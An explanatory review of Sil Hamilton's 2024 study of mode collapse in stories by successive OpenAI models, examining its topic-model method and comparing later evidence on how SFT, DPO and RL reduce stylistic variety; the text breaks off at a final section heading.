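# Mode collapse in stories by aligned GPT models: Sil Hamilton's 2024 study and the later evidence

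## Implied authors, alignment training and mode collapse

In *Detecting Mode Collapse in Language Models via Narration* (2024), Sil Hamilton argued that successive OpenAI language models, with more alignment training, lost the ability to write stories as different authors. Alignment training turns a text predictor into an obliging assistant. Hamilton collected 4,374 stories from three models and judged that the newest, gpt-3.5-turbo, produced much the same material whatever kind of author the prompt requested. Hamilton called this fault "mode collapse", a term from research on image generators, and suspected that too much alignment caused it.

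### The author in the text

The literary half of the claim depends on the idea of an implied author. The critic Wayne Booth introduced the term in 1961, and the narrative theorist Seymour Chatman later included it in a diagram of how stories reach their readers. In Chatman's *Story and Discourse* (1978), the real author is the person who wrote the text and is outside it. The narrator tells the story from inside the text, though some stories barely have one. The implied author is the author a reader reconstructs from the whole text, the one who seems to have chosen its narrator, events and words.

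Suppose a tax inspector writes a story in which a landlord describes his own kindness. The landlord says he waived a late fee, then mentions in passing that the heating has been off since November and that the tenant's daughter has a cough. The narrator is the landlord. The implied author finds him contemptible and trusts the reader to notice the cough. The real author is the tax inspector, who may be a landlord himself and may have written the story to win a competition.

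Different works by one real author can also have different implied authors. Booth's example, which Chatman repeats, is Henry Fielding. Readers infer a writer worried about ambition and public life from *Jonathan Wild*, a solemn moralist from *Amelia*, and a joker from *Joseph Andrews*. Chatman held that every narrative has an implied author, even one composed by a committee or by "random-number generation by a computer". The concept therefore applies to a language model's stories. A reader can infer an author from the text without deciding whether the model has intentions or a self.

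Implied authors are harder to measure. Schmid's handbook entry *Implied Author* (2013) collects objections to the concept, two of which matter here. Different readers reconstruct different implied authors from the same text, and one reader may reconstruct a different one on a second reading. The critics Kindt and Müller also complained that nobody had shown how to identify the implied author of a given work. Counting implied authors by machine therefore requires a countable proxy, and Hamilton chose shared topics and vocabulary. This proxy can miss a good deal. For example, rewriting the landlord's story to portray him with admiration would change its implied author but keep most of its nouns.

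Hamilton asked whether models can vary the implied author, which the paper also calls the "virtual author". People sometimes loosely call this subject "narrator voice", but in Chatman's scheme the voice belongs to the narrator, and the implied author "has no voice". Point of view is also separate, since a story can show events as one character perceives them while someone else narrates. A model might write stories narrated by a gruff sailor, a prim governess and an all-knowing third-person narrator, yet end each in reconciliation and spell out its moral. A reader would infer the same author behind all three.

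### From base model to assistant

A large language model starts as a base model, trained to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across a huge collection of text by many writers. The best prediction depends heavily on who seems to be writing. A sermon and a forum rant continue differently even when they share a subject, so training rewards a model for picking up signs of authorship. When a prompt leaves the author open, a good predictor spreads its probability over the many writers who might have begun that way. Repeated samples from a base model should therefore imitate different writers, though not necessarily well. Hamilton described the early models' personalities as incoherent, which made them poor conversationalists but useful for sampling literature from many perspectives.

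Post-training is everything that developers do to the model afterwards. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the recipe behind InstructGPT, the OpenAI model from which Hamilton's three descend. The first stage is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example responses. SFT on examples of someone following instructions is usually called instruction tuning. About 40 contractors supplied the human data, and the demonstrations covered some 13,000 prompts. The model still learns to predict the next token at this stage, but the text now comes from a small group of people doing the same job. The researchers also put people's ratings ahead of accurate prediction. The model's predictions of unseen demonstrations began to get worse after one pass through the examples, but the researchers made 16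 passes because the extra training raised the scores that people gave its answers.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) comes next. Labelers ranked between four and nine responses to the same prompt, and the researchers fitted a separate reward model to those rankings. For a prompt x, a preferred response y₁ and a rejected response y₂, the reward model learns scores r that minimize

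−log σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)),

where σ converts the difference in scores into a probability that a labeler prefers the first response. An algorithm called PPO then adjusts the language model so that its own responses score highly. Nothing in the score itself favors variety. If one story earns the top mark, a model that cares only about the mark should write that story every time.

Ouyang and colleagues restrained this tendency with a Kullback–Leibler (KL) penalty, which grows as the model's probabilities drift away from those it had after SFT. If the penalty has strength β, the optimal model multiplies the SFT model's probability for each response by exp(r/β), where r is the reward model's score, and rescales the results to sum to 1. Suppose two stories were equally likely after SFT and the reward model scores one of them a single point higher. With β = 1, the favored story becomes about 2.7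 times as likely as the other. With β = 0.1, it becomes about 22,000 times as likely. Real training runs stop short of this optimum, but the arithmetic shows how a mild preference among raters can become a near-certainty in the model.

Many developers have since replaced the reward model and PPO with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the language model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. DPO has the same optimum, so the same arithmetic applies. None of Hamilton's three models was a base model, since the oldest had gone through instruction tuning alone and the two later ones through RLHF as well.

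### Mode collapse and its neighbors

The term "mode collapse" comes from generative adversarial networks (GANs), a way of building image generators. One network, the generator, turns random numbers into images, and a second, the discriminator, learns to tell those images from real ones. A mode is a peak in a probability distribution, and real data usually have many. Photographs of animals, for example, cluster around dogs, horses, parrots and other animals. Goodfellow's *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) def­ines mode collapse as occurring when the generator maps many different random inputs to the same output. The standard demonstration uses a toy dataset with several separate clusters of points. The generator produces points from only one cluster at a time and moves to another whenever the discriminator learns to reject the current one.

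Goodfellow noted that complete collapse is rare but partial collapse is common. For example, a generator might produce many pictures of the same dog from different views. Partial collapse is the useful comparison for fiction, because two texts may tell the same story without sharing a sentence.

Hamilton explained collapse in GANs as overfitting, or training too long on the examples. *Convergence Problems with Generative Adversarial Networks (GANs)* (2018) offers a better parallel. It derives a pressure on the generator to favor a single output from the form of the training objective. If the discriminator stays fixed, the generator does best by repeating the output that the discriminator is most likely to accept as real. Without the KL penalty, a language model trained against a fixed reward model would be under much the same pressure.

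The term "mode collapse", borrowed from work on GANs, assumes that a model should reproduce the distribution of its data. A GAN is meant to do this, so a missing cluster is a failure. Developers don't set that goal for an assistant. If a model estimates an 80 percent chance that a statement is true, they want it to answer "probably" every time, rather than "yes" four times out of five and "no" the fifth. Narrow output is a fault only where someone wants variety, and fiction is a fairly clear case of this.

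Mode collapse is easily confused with *model* collapse, in which models trained on the output of earlier models lose the rarer features of human writing over successive generations. Mode collapse can affect even a model trained only on human writing.

Low sampling temperature can also be mistaken for mode collapse. Temperature (T) is a setting the user chooses when generating text. It raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales, so at T = 0.5 a 60–40 split between two words becomes roughly 69–31. Any model grows more repetitive as the temperature falls, but the ranking of the words stays the same and the user can undo the effect by raising the temperature. Mode collapse is in the probabilities the model computes before temperature is applied.

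"Mode collapse" covers two complaints about a story-writing model, which *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026) distinguishes as default collapse and loss of in-context steerability. Default collapse is narrow output when the prompt specifies no author or perspective. *Steer Model beyond Assistant* (2026) defines steerability as the capacity to follow a broad range of user-specified goals. Here it means the ability to adopt an author or perspective on request.

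A model can lose variety in its default stories and remain steerable, or keep the variety and steer poorly. Suppose two models are each given the prompt "write a story about a harbor" a hundred times. A model with default collapse but good steerability might return ninety stories about a wise old lighthouse keeper, yet produce a convincing version when asked to write the story as a bitter customs officer would. A model with varied defaults but poor steerability might return a hundred quite different stories, yet when asked for the customs officer's version, return a hundred more that no reader would attribute to one. Hamilton's conclusion that aligned models become unable to take on many perspectives is about steerability, and repetitive stories alone do not establish it.

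### The first reports, 2022–2023

The argument over mode collapse in language models began on an internet forum more than a year before Hamilton's paper. On November 8, 2022, the pseudonymous researcher janus, then at the AI safety company Conjecture, published *Mysteries of mode collapse*, which compared OpenAI's instruction-following text-davinci-002 with davinci, a base model. Both models are now long obsolete. Asked "are bugs real?" at temperature 1, text-davinci-002 gave nearly the same answer every time (that there is no one answer), often with more than 99 percent of the probability on a single next token. When the prompt asked for a random integer between 0 and 100, davinci spread its probability fairly evenly, slightly favoring 42, while text-davinci-002 strongly favored 97.

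Fiction also became less varied. When janus tried to generate comic forum anecdotes about a lawyer whose client is an AI system, the narrator kept walking out just as the story got going. This puzzled janus more than the stock answers did, because the training examples seemed unlikely to have included anything like it.

janus also checked whether a higher temperature would restore variety. At 1.4 little changed. At 1.9 the text fell apart into nonsense, though until it did so the model held to its usual answer. In another test janus rewrote part of an answer and let the model carry on from there, and the new text often drifted back to the old ending, once word for word. janus called such endings attractors. Yet a different prompt could sometimes break the pattern. When the prompt imitated a session with the Python programming language, text-davinci-002 produced random numbers more evenly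 than davinci did. In later terms, the model's defaults had collapsed while some of its steerability survived.

For all this, janus closely examined token probabilities and samples on prompts janus had chosen, but did not count results across a large set of stories. The most vivid case was a secondhand account from Paul Christiano, formerly of OpenAI, of a model that researchers there had accidentally over-trained on a reward for positive sentiment. Its continuation of any fiction prompt ended up at a wedding party. At least once, it broke off its story and started an unrelated one with a wedding in it.

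The post's original title named RLHF as the cause of mode collapse. On November 19, 2022, janus published a correction: several credible sources had said that OpenAI did not train text-davinci-002 with RLHF. OpenAI later described the method as supervised fine-tuning on human-written demonstrations and on model outputs that labelers had rated seven out of seven. The correction left the observations intact but removed the main evidence that RLHF explained them. RLHF could still have played a role, because the top-rated outputs came from a mix of previously trained models, and fine-tuning on them might have reproduced patterns that RLHF had created in those models. The wedding-party model had also been trained against a reward.

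A reply from the same company, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, followed on March 20, 2023. It added text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had trained with RLHF, and a more suitable base model, code-davinci-002. It measured entropy, which is zero when a model puts all its probability on one number and about 6.7 bits when the probability is spread evenly over the integers from 0 to 100. The RLHF model did not fixate on 97, and across four prompts the base model's entropy was not consistently higher. The reply also tried the lawyer anecdote on davinci, the older model without instruction training. According to its own list, the narrator or another character left in six of ten completions. However, the test used a temperature of 0.3, which makes any model repeat itself more.

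The reply also gave a theoretical reason: RLHF includes a KL penalty that holds the model near its starting point, and ordinary fine-tuning usually has none. This argument is weak because, in Ouyang and colleagues' published recipe, the penalty ties the model to its state after SFT, so it cannot restore variety that SFT has already removed. The reply conceded that OpenAI's GPT-4 report showed an RLHF model with lower entropy on some tasks, and concluded only that its writer knew of no strong argument that RLHF should cause *more* collapse than fine-tuning does.

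A commenter on the reply thought it had measured the wrong thing. In the commenter's experience, text-davinci-003 was much harder to steer than text-davinci-002. It turned every attempt at classical Japanese verse into sentimental greeting-card verse, while text-davinci-002 was mediocre by default but easy to prompt into something else. Next-token entropy could miss this difference, because a model with a dozen ways to phrase each sentence has high entropy even if every story ends at a wedding. The commenter suggested comparing the content of whole texts, using something like topic modeling. The reply's author had already tried measuring distances between numerical representations of the completions, but gave up when similar texts came out far apart.

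Hamilton used a topic model to compare whole stories, and reported knowing of no earlier published report of mode collapse in language models.

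## Hamilton's experiment and whether its conclusion follows

Hamilton asked three OpenAI models for short stories and varied the author requested in each prompt. The oldest, davinci-instruct-beta, had received only instruction tuning. OpenAI added RLHF for text-davinci-003 and then tuned gpt-3.5-turbo further for conversation. Hamilton chose these models because all three descend from InstructGPT, and treated them as having successively more alignment training.

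### The design

Each prompt opened with "you are" or "write in the style of" and set up to six variables. Four described the author: education (none or educated), sexual orientation (straight or queer), ethnicity (white American or Black American) and gender (cisgender male or cisgender female). The fifth was the audience (one person or a group). Hamilton could leave any of these five unspecified. The sixth was the kind of writing (a story, a political allegory or a folktale). One prompt read "You are a white American person. Write a 250 word folktale."

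Two openings and six variables with three settings each give 2 × 3⁶ = 1,458 prompts. The three models produced 4,374 stories, so each model answered each prompt once. Hamilton set the temperature to 1.0 and capped each story at 400 tokens, or about 300 words.

Only 18 of the 1,458 prompts left all four of the author's characteristics open, so the experiment is almost entirely a test of steerability and provides little evidence on default collapse. With one story per prompt, it is also hard to tell whether two stories differ because of the requested author or because of random sampling. Pooling the stories helps, since each setting of each of the six variables covers 486 stories per model.

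### How BERTopic finds topics

Hamilton compared the stories using a topic model called BERTopic. According to Grootendorst's *BERTopic* (2022), the program first converts each document into an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that texts with similar meanings have similar lists. It then shortens the lists, because when they are very long, nearly all documents are about equally far apart. Finally, a clustering algorithm called HDBSCAN finds dense groups of documents and leaves the rest unassigned, as outliers.

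Individual words matter only in the last step, when BERTopic labels the clusters. It joins all the documents in a cluster and gives each term t in cluster c a weight:

W = tf(t, c) × log(1 + A / tf(t)),

where tf(t, c) is the number of times the term occurs in that cluster, tf(t) is the number of times it occurs in all clusters together, and A is the average number of words per cluster. Suppose A is 10,000 and "kofi" occurs 60 times in one cluster and nowhere else. Its weight is about 307. If "said" also occurs 60 times in that cluster but 3,000 times overall, its weight is only about 88. "Kofi" goes into the label.

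Hamilton wrote that BERTopic groups documents with a high degree of lexical overlap. This is slightly inaccurate, since BERTopic clusters documents by similarity of meaning and uses their vocabulary to label the clusters. Two stories with the same plot told in different words could easily end up in the same cluster.

Hamilton took a larger number of topics as a sign of repetition. To see why, suppose four models write ten stories each, and a cluster needs at least three similar stories.

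| The ten stories | Topics found | Unassigned stories |
|---|---|---|
| Ten unrelated plots | 0 | 10 |
| Ten incoherent rambles | 0 | 10 |
| Four about a magic tree, three about a chosen leader, three about a tired office worker | 3 | 0 |
| Ten about a magic tree | 1 | 0 |

The model with three topics is more repetitive than the one with ten unrelated plots, which has no topics. But the most repetitive model has only one topic, and the incoherent model has no topics, the same as the varied one.

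### What the models wrote

BERTopic found more topics in the stories by gpt-3.5-turbo than in those by either older model. Most of the older models' stories did not fit any coherent topic, and the topics that did form had vague labels made of common words such as "said," "I'm," "just" and "know." The newer model's topics were much more specific, with labels such as "kofi, tree, village, man" and "people, chosen ones, leader." Hamilton also read through the stories and found that gpt-3.5-turbo kept returning to certain names, including Amara, Rachel and Mary. The other models used these names less often or never, but the paper does not report the frequencies.

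The appendix prints each model's answer to the folktale prompt quoted above. davinci-instruct-beta's story is hardly a folktale. An elaborately dressed woman in new jeans walks downtown with a concrete block tumbling behind her, a voice from an abandoned subway warns her about the "hootin' hoots," and she ends up inside a tower. text-davinci-003 wrote about Mei, a kind girl in a small Chinese village who hears a strange noise from a mountain and goes to help. gpt-3.5-turbo wrote about Aria, a kind girl in a small forest village who sings to a lonely tree until its leaves grow back.

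The first story is clearly different from the other two, which have a good deal in common. Both open with "Once upon a time" and soon mention the heroine's kindness and taste for adventure. The appendix's other prompt, for a story by an American man, produced a similar split. davinci-instruct-beta wrote in the first person about a man who fixes his car and kisses his roommate. Both later models wrote in the third person about a man called John who feels a sense of peace or calm at the end of his working day.

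To get from these results to the conclusion that alignment training made models unable to write as different authors, Hamilton needs four premises:

1. Stories that share a topic share an implied author.
2. More detected topics mean more repetition.
3. gpt-3.5-turbo's topics appear whatever author the prompt requests.
4. Alignment training caused the difference between the models.

### Does a shared topic show a shared author?

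Hamilton described topic analysis as a routine technique in stylometry, the quantitative study of writing style. Two points support using it here. *The Topic Confusion Task* (2021), on identifying authors from their texts, notes that a short document has room for only some of the words that could describe its subject, so the words a writer chooses for a topic partly reflect who the writer is. Hamilton's prompts also left the subject open, so the choice to set a folktale around a lonely tree in a forest is the kind from which readers infer an author.

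Yet researchers who study authorship often try hard to keep topic out of their measurements. Wegmann, Schraagen and Nguyen (2022) point out in *Same Author or Just Same Topic?* that people tend to write about certain subjects, so a system trained to recognize authors may learn their subjects as well as their style. Wang (2023) collects examples of how much this matters in *Authorship identification under domain shift*. In one controlled experiment, the accuracy of a classifier based on three-character sequences fell from 100 percent to 44.6 percent when the researchers swapped the training and test domains. Another system, using only content words, scored 0.95 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect) on a benchmark meant to test authorship across topics.

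Topic can stand in for authorship when different authors write about different things. But Hamilton needed to know whether a model changes its manner when it tells similar stories as different people. BERTopic is poorly suited to measuring this because it groups texts by meaning. A sentimental story and a sarcastic story about a lonely tree could fall in the same cluster despite having very different implied authors.

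Some of Hamilton's stories may also have lost their endings before the clustering began. BERTopic's *Tips & Tricks* warns that the embedding step cuts off documents that run to several paragraphs. A folktale often states its moral in the last few lines, where a reader learns most about the author's attitude.

The repeated names and plots are better evidence than the topics. If a model tells the story of Amara and the village tree in the same tone for a dozen supposed authors, readers will probably infer that one author wrote them all. But that conclusion comes from reading the stories, and Hamilton did not systematically describe their tone.

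### Do more topics mean more repetition?

The specific labels and recurring names in gpt-3.5-turbo's stories fit the third row of the toy table, in which a model returns to a few plots. The older models' unassigned stories are harder to interpret. They may have been varied, or too incoherent to resemble one another, or they may have failed to follow the prompt in different ways, as davinci-instruct-beta's downtown folktale did. A model that can't follow the instruction to write a folktale won't produce a cluster of folktales, but that doesn't show it can adopt many perspectives.

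This objection is stronger against davinci-instruct-beta than against text-davinci-003. The text-davinci-003 stories printed in the paper are fluent and roughly follow their prompts, yet most of that model's stories also formed no coherent topic. The comparison between text-davinci-003 and gpt-3.5-turbo is therefore the paper's best evidence that repetition increased.

The argument would be stronger with numbers. Outliers are common even in human writing on well-defined subjects. In an example from BERTopic's documentation that uses posts from 20 internet newsgroups, 4,630 posts were not assigned to any topic, while the largest topic held 693. BERTopic labels this leftover group too, here with "can," "your," "will" and "any." Hamilton's vague topics for the older models look similar, so some of them may be leftovers. Hamilton did tell BERTopic to ignore common English words, but the documentation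 recommends doing this after clustering, when it changes only the labels.

BERTopic can also give different results when rerun with the same settings, according to *Holistic Evaluations of Topic Models* (2025), which tracked the number of unassigned texts under different settings. Hamilton did not report repeated runs or the minimum cluster size.

It is also unclear whether Hamilton ran BERTopic once on all the stories or separately for each model. He describes fitting it to "stories clustered by model" and then plots all three models against one set of topics, numbered from 0 to 80. If the fits were separate, topic 12 for one model would be unrelated to topic 12 for another. BERTopic's documentation explains how to match topics between separate fits, but Hamilton did not report doing so. The share of each model's stories that fell in a specific topic and the size of its largest topics would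 have been easier to interpret than the plot.

### Do the topics ignore the requested author?

Hamilton inspected the stories by hand and judged that gpt-3.5-turbo's topics appeared under all the demographic descriptions. This premise bears most directly on steerability, and the design would have made it easy to test. The paper, however, has no table showing how many stories in each topic came from each kind of prompt. If a topic contained 60 stories and the requested ethnicity made no difference, about 20 should come from prompts for white American authors, 20 from prompts for Black American authors and 20 from prompts that left ethnicity out.

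Some of the evidence could count against Hamilton's conclusion, depending on which prompts produced it. Kofi is a Ghanaian name. If most of the stories about Kofi came from prompts for Black American authors, gpt-3.5-turbo was responding to the requested author, though through a crude association between Black Americans and African villages. Hamilton wrote that certain names recurred even when the demographic descriptors changed, which weakens this explanation. But a name could recur under every descriptor and still be ten times as common under one of them.

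Genre is another complication. A third of the prompts asked for folktales and another third for political allegories. Trees and villages are standard folktale material, and "people, chosen ones, leader" sounds like the plot of an allegory. Because Hamilton combined every setting with every other, each demographic description appeared equally often in the folktale prompts. A topic made up of folktales would therefore include stories from every demographic description even if gpt-3.5-turbo had given each author a distinct voice. But genre can't be the whole explanation, since the older models received the same folktale prompts and their stories did not form comparable clusters.

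The labels "educated" and "straight" give very little information about how someone writes, and Hamilton had no stories by real people from these groups to show what differences to expect. A model could reasonably write the same story for an educated author as for an author of unspecified education. Hamilton also didn't test whether the model could imitate a named novelist or a passage included in the prompt, which it might do well even if it ignored both labels. At most, the stories show that gpt-3.5-turbo responded weakly to short demographic labels.

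### Was alignment the cause?

Alignment training is a plausible cause of the mode collapse, but much else also changed between these models. RLHF rewards high scores and not variety, and janus had already described repetitive output from an instruction-tuned model. gpt-3.5-turbo had also received the most alignment training of the three models, according to OpenAI's descriptions.

*A Comprehensive Capability Analysis of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 Series Models* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2023) uses OpenAI's documentation to reconstruct how most of the models were derived from one another. The original GPT-3 base model, davinci, had 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers a network learns). In 2022 OpenAI released code-davinci-002, the base for the GPT-3.5 series, which had also trained on billions of lines of computer code. Supervised fine-tuning turned it into text-davinci-002, and RLHF then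 produced text-davinci-003. OpenAI built gpt-3.5-turbo from text-davinci-003, optimized it for chat, and offered it at a tenth of the price.

| Model | Underlying model | Alignment training |
|---|---|---|
| davinci-instruct-beta | GPT-3 | Instruction tuning |
| text-davinci-003 | GPT-3.5 | Supervised fine-tuning, then RLHF |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | GPT-3.5, possibly in a smaller version | As above, with further tuning for chat |

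The step from davinci-instruct-beta to text-davinci-003 therefore both added RLHF and replaced the underlying model. The starting model is also uncertain. *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of their Prompts?* (2021) rejected OpenAI's early Instruct models for research because OpenAI had not documented their training data and at least two successive versions appeared while the researchers were writing.

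Gpt-3.5-turbo may have been smaller than text-davinci-003. Hamilton gave all three models 175 billion parameters, but Ye and colleagues suspected that gpt-3.5-turbo had fewer. A language model's last layer converts an internal list of numbers into a score for every possible next token, so the length of that list limits how the scores can vary. *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (2024) used nearly 6,000 sets of next-token probabilities to infer that gpt-3.5-turbo's list probably had 4,096 entries. Most known models of that width have around 7 billion parameters. That figure is only an educated guess for gpt-3.5-turbo because it is based on other models, and OpenAI may have changed the model over time. But if it is roughly right, gpt-3.5-turbo was not simply text-davinci-003 with more alignment training, and a smaller network might have produced a narrower range of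 stories even before alignment.

The prompt format also changed. OpenAI's *GPT-4 API general availability* (2023) explains that the older interface continued freeform text, while the chat interface divides a prompt into structured messages. gpt-3.5-turbo received its instructions as part of a conversation with an assistant, which alone could have encouraged a more standard response.

The timing of the change also fits Hamilton's explanation poorly. If RLHF were the main cause, the topic analysis should have separated text-davinci-003 from davinci-instruct-beta. Instead, it grouped those two together and separated gpt-3.5-turbo from both. Chat tuning, model size or prompt format could explain this at least as well as RLHF. The result could also mean that alignment training does little until it passes some threshold, but three models are too few to find one. In the appendix's two examples,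 however, text-davinci-003 already sounds much more like gpt-3.5-turbo than like davinci-instruct-beta. Two examples are too few to establish where the change happened, but they suggest that BERTopic may have missed a change in style that a reader would notice.

Hamilton's comparison did not include a base model, so even a perfect measurement could not have shown how much variety alignment training had removed. Later studies have compared base and aligned models directly.

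### How far the conclusion goes

Hamilton is inconsistent about how serious the problem is. The abstract describes models with mode collapse as "unable to assume a multiplicity of perspectives," while the discussion places gpt-3.5-turbo "on the threshold of failing to generalize over the author." The second claim is more cautious, but it also depends on the missing cross-tabulation. Showing that models are unable to take on multiple perspectives would require evidence that other ways of asking also fail, and Hamilton tried only two phrasings in total. In the conclusion, Hamilton also warns social scientists that gpt-3.5-turbo may imitate demographic groups less accurately than GPT-2 or GPT-3, but the study did not test either base model or measure accuracy.

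The experiment still supports the narrower claim that gpt-3.5-turbo probably repeated names and plots more than text-davinci-003 did when prompted with short demographic labels. That was worth reporting, but Hamilton was wrong to think it was the first report of mode collapse in a language model, because janus had reported it earlier.

Nobody can now repeat the experiment exactly. OpenAI scheduled both older models for retirement on January 4, 2024, before the workshop published Hamilton's paper that March. OpenAI's *Deprecations* page listed October 23, 2026 as the shutdown date for gpt-3.5-turbo, and its *All models* page now lists that model as shut down. Hamilton anticipated the problem and urged other researchers to use models with downloadable weights, such as Llama 2 and Mistral, which a developer cannot withdraw from anyone who already has a copy.

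## Whether alignment training makes stories more alike, and why

Hamilton had no base model for comparison, and OpenAI gave outsiders little chance to examine its models between training stages. OLMo, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, is more useful here because the institute publishes the base model, the training data and a copy of the model saved after each stage of post-training. In *Narrative Flattening*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had four 32-billion-parameter versions of OLMo continue the same stories: the base model and the copies saved after SFT, DPO and a final round of reinforcement learning (RL). The rewards in the final round come from checks that a program can run, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct, so it isn't RLHF. The DPO stage is the one that trains on preferences between responses.

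### Following one model through training

Of the human stories, 3,023 were published in *The New Yorker* between 1945 and 2019. Another 230 came from *Tell Me a Story*, a collection by 28 recruited writers who worked from prompts in workshops, and 100 came from StoryStar, a website where anyone can publish. Li and colleagues cut each story at four points, from 40 to 90 percent of the way through, and had each version of the model write five continuations from each cut. They compared the continuations with the author's own ending.

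To measure style, they used a program that converts each sentence into a list of numbers meant to reflect how it is written rather than what it is about. This avoids the main weakness of BERTopic, which groups stories by meaning. They averaged the numbers over each continuation and measured how much the averages varied between stories. For *The New Yorker*, the base model's variance was 6.03 times the human level. It fell to 0.84 times after SFT and 0.49 after DPO, and was 0.52 after RL.

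Training also changed the content of the endings. Sentences expressing anger, annoyance, disapproval or disgust fell from 47 percent of the base model's endings to 8 percent of the final model's, below the 20 percent in the human endings. Emotionally neutral sentences rose from 13 percent to 45 percent, above the human authors' 29 percent.

Any single writer would vary less than several decades of *New Yorker* contributors, so Li and colleagues also compared the five continuations that each version wrote from the same opening. The variance among these continuations fell to 0.83 of the base model's after SFT, 0.37 after DPO and 0.43 after RL. But the average distance between pairs of continuations rose slightly after SFT, so only the drop after DPO and RL is clear.

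The final model also wrote in much the same style whichever source it was continuing. The largest difference in style between the human sources was 0.61, while the largest difference between the model's continuations of them was 0.01 on the same scale. This happened even though the model was given at least 40 percent of each story and instructed to keep the tone, style and voice. The result is partly a failure of steerability, and not default collapse in the strict sense, because the opening gives the model an author to imitate.

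### How much of the fall is training

The figure of six times the human level is misleading because the base model's *New Yorker* continuations averaged only 12 sentences, against 56 for the human endings, and averages over so few sentences vary more by chance. When Li and colleagues based every average on eight sentences, the base model's variance fell to 2.50 times the human level. The later versions were still below the human level, at 0.44, 0.27 and 0.29 times.

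The base model also received a different prompt. It was given only the opening of the story, while the later versions received the opening in a chat message with instructions to continue it. To separate the effect of the prompt from that of the training, Li and colleagues gave the base model a similar instruction in plain text. The table shows the resulting style variance, with the human level set to 1 for each source. They recalculated every figure on matched stories, so the *New Yorker* column differs from the numbers above.

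| Version | *The New Yorker* | *Tell Me a Story* | StoryStar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base, opening only | 3.02 | 0.75 | 0.95 |
| Base, with instruction | 0.70 | 0.78 | 1.01 |
| After SFT | 0.52 | 0.58 | 1.45 |
| After DPO | 0.34 | 0.51 | 0.31 |
| After RL | 0.37 | 0.52 | 0.33 |

The instruction alone removed all of the base model's excess variety on *The New Yorker*, the only source where it had any. SFT then reduced stylistic variety for two sources and increased it for StoryStar. The versions after SFT, DPO and RL all received the same prompt format, and DPO lowered the variance for all three sources. The table therefore supports a smaller fall in variance than the headline figures suggest, from 0.7–1.0 times the human level to 0.3–0.5 times.

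Li and colleagues compared base and instruction-tuned versions of three other model families, Qwen2.5, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 3, on the same three sources. Style variance fell in five of the nine comparisons and rose in four, including all three for Llama 3.1. The share of sentences expressing conflict, surprise or curiosity fell in all nine, so the loss of emotional intensity seems more general than the loss of stylistic range.

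No readers took part in the study, so it can't show whether people would attribute the final model's continuations to one implied author.

### Which stage loses the variety

Earlier work suggested RLHF as a cause. Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, found that models wrote less varied summaries after RLHF than after SFT alone. But Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) note in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* that the study found no meaningful difference when models followed general instructions.

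Whether alignment training makes stories more alike appears to depend on the training data. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) followed two smaller OLMo 3 models through SFT, DPO and RL. The Think model, which writes out its reasoning before answering, learned during SFT from examples generated by just two other models. The Instruct model's examples came from a wider range of sources. The researchers drew 16 responses to each prompt on 15 kinds of task and measured how much they differed in meaning.

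SFT removed 62 percent of the base model's variety in the Think model, and DPO removed only another 4 points. In the Instruct model, SFT removed 38 percent and DPO another 23 points. The two models kept similar shares of the original variety, 34 percent for Think and 38 percent for Instruct. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the training data, because the Instruct model's SFT started from the Think model after its own SFT and so partly reversed the earlier loss. Still, it shows that the same methods in the same order can remove different amounts of variety at each stage.

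Karouzos and colleagues also tested models trained with RL directly from the base model. These kept 93 percent of the base model's variety on average, so RL does not inherently narrow a model's output.

One of the 15 tasks was writing stories from short premises, which is a closer test of default collapse than continuing a published author's work. The researchers estimated how many distinct responses each set contained, counting near-duplicates as one. The base model's 16 stories counted as about 6.9 distinct ones, and the fully trained models' as about 2.6. Over the same training, the Think model's vocabulary became more varied even though its stories became more alike in content, so a study that measured only vocabulary would have found an increase in diversity.

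SFT does not always narrow a model either. Skobelev and colleagues fine-tuned four models on people's survey answers and programs people had written. With enough examples, the variety of the models' output moved toward that of the human data, whether it had started too low or too high. They did not test fiction, but the result suggests SFT on the work of many novelists could have a very different effect from SFT on the work of two chatbots.

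### Is the lost variety worth keeping?

Some of the base model's variety is bad writing. In Li and colleagues' *New Yorker* test, the base model's sentences averaged about 41 words, against 16 for the human authors, which suggests that much of its text was badly formed. When Karouzos and colleagues had another language model compare stories, it chose the fully trained models' stories over the base model's more than 97 percent of the time. If alignment training mostly removes incoherent stories, the fall in variety is not a problem.

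Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, built a measure to deal with this problem. For each pair of stories, a judging model rates the quality of both and their similarity, all from 0 to 1. The pair's score is

quality of first × quality of second × (1 − similarity).

They applied it to stories from 100 creative-writing prompts. Models trained with DPO or RL produced stories that were more alike than those from base models or models trained with SFT alone, but the DPO and RL models scored higher when quality was also counted.

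In this measure, however, a large gain in quality can hide a large loss of variety. Suppose a base model writes two stories of quality 0.4 with a similarity of 0.2. The pair scores 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.128. If an aligned model writes two stories of quality 0.8 with a similarity of 0.7, that pair scores higher, at 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.192, even though its stories are far more alike.

The better test is to discard the bad outputs and compare the rest. Shypula and colleagues did this for computer programs, keeping only those that ran without errors. The working programs from models trained with DPO or RL were more repetitive than those from models with SFT alone. Karouzos and colleagues made a similar comparison on six tasks with checkable answers. On one instruction-following test, 83 percent of the lost variety was still missing when they counted only correct responses. On one programming test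 the figure was below 10 percent, so nearly all of that loss came from removing errors.

Neither group did this for stories, which have no correct answer to check. The human endings are the best substitute. Professional fiction is coherent, yet the final OLMo model's continuations had only about half as much stylistic variance, or less after controlling for length. Good writing evidently doesn't require that much uniformity. The objection holds for someone who wants one readable story, for whom an aligned model is usually the better choice, but it is much weaker for someone who wants a hundred.

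### How a slight preference becomes a near-certainty

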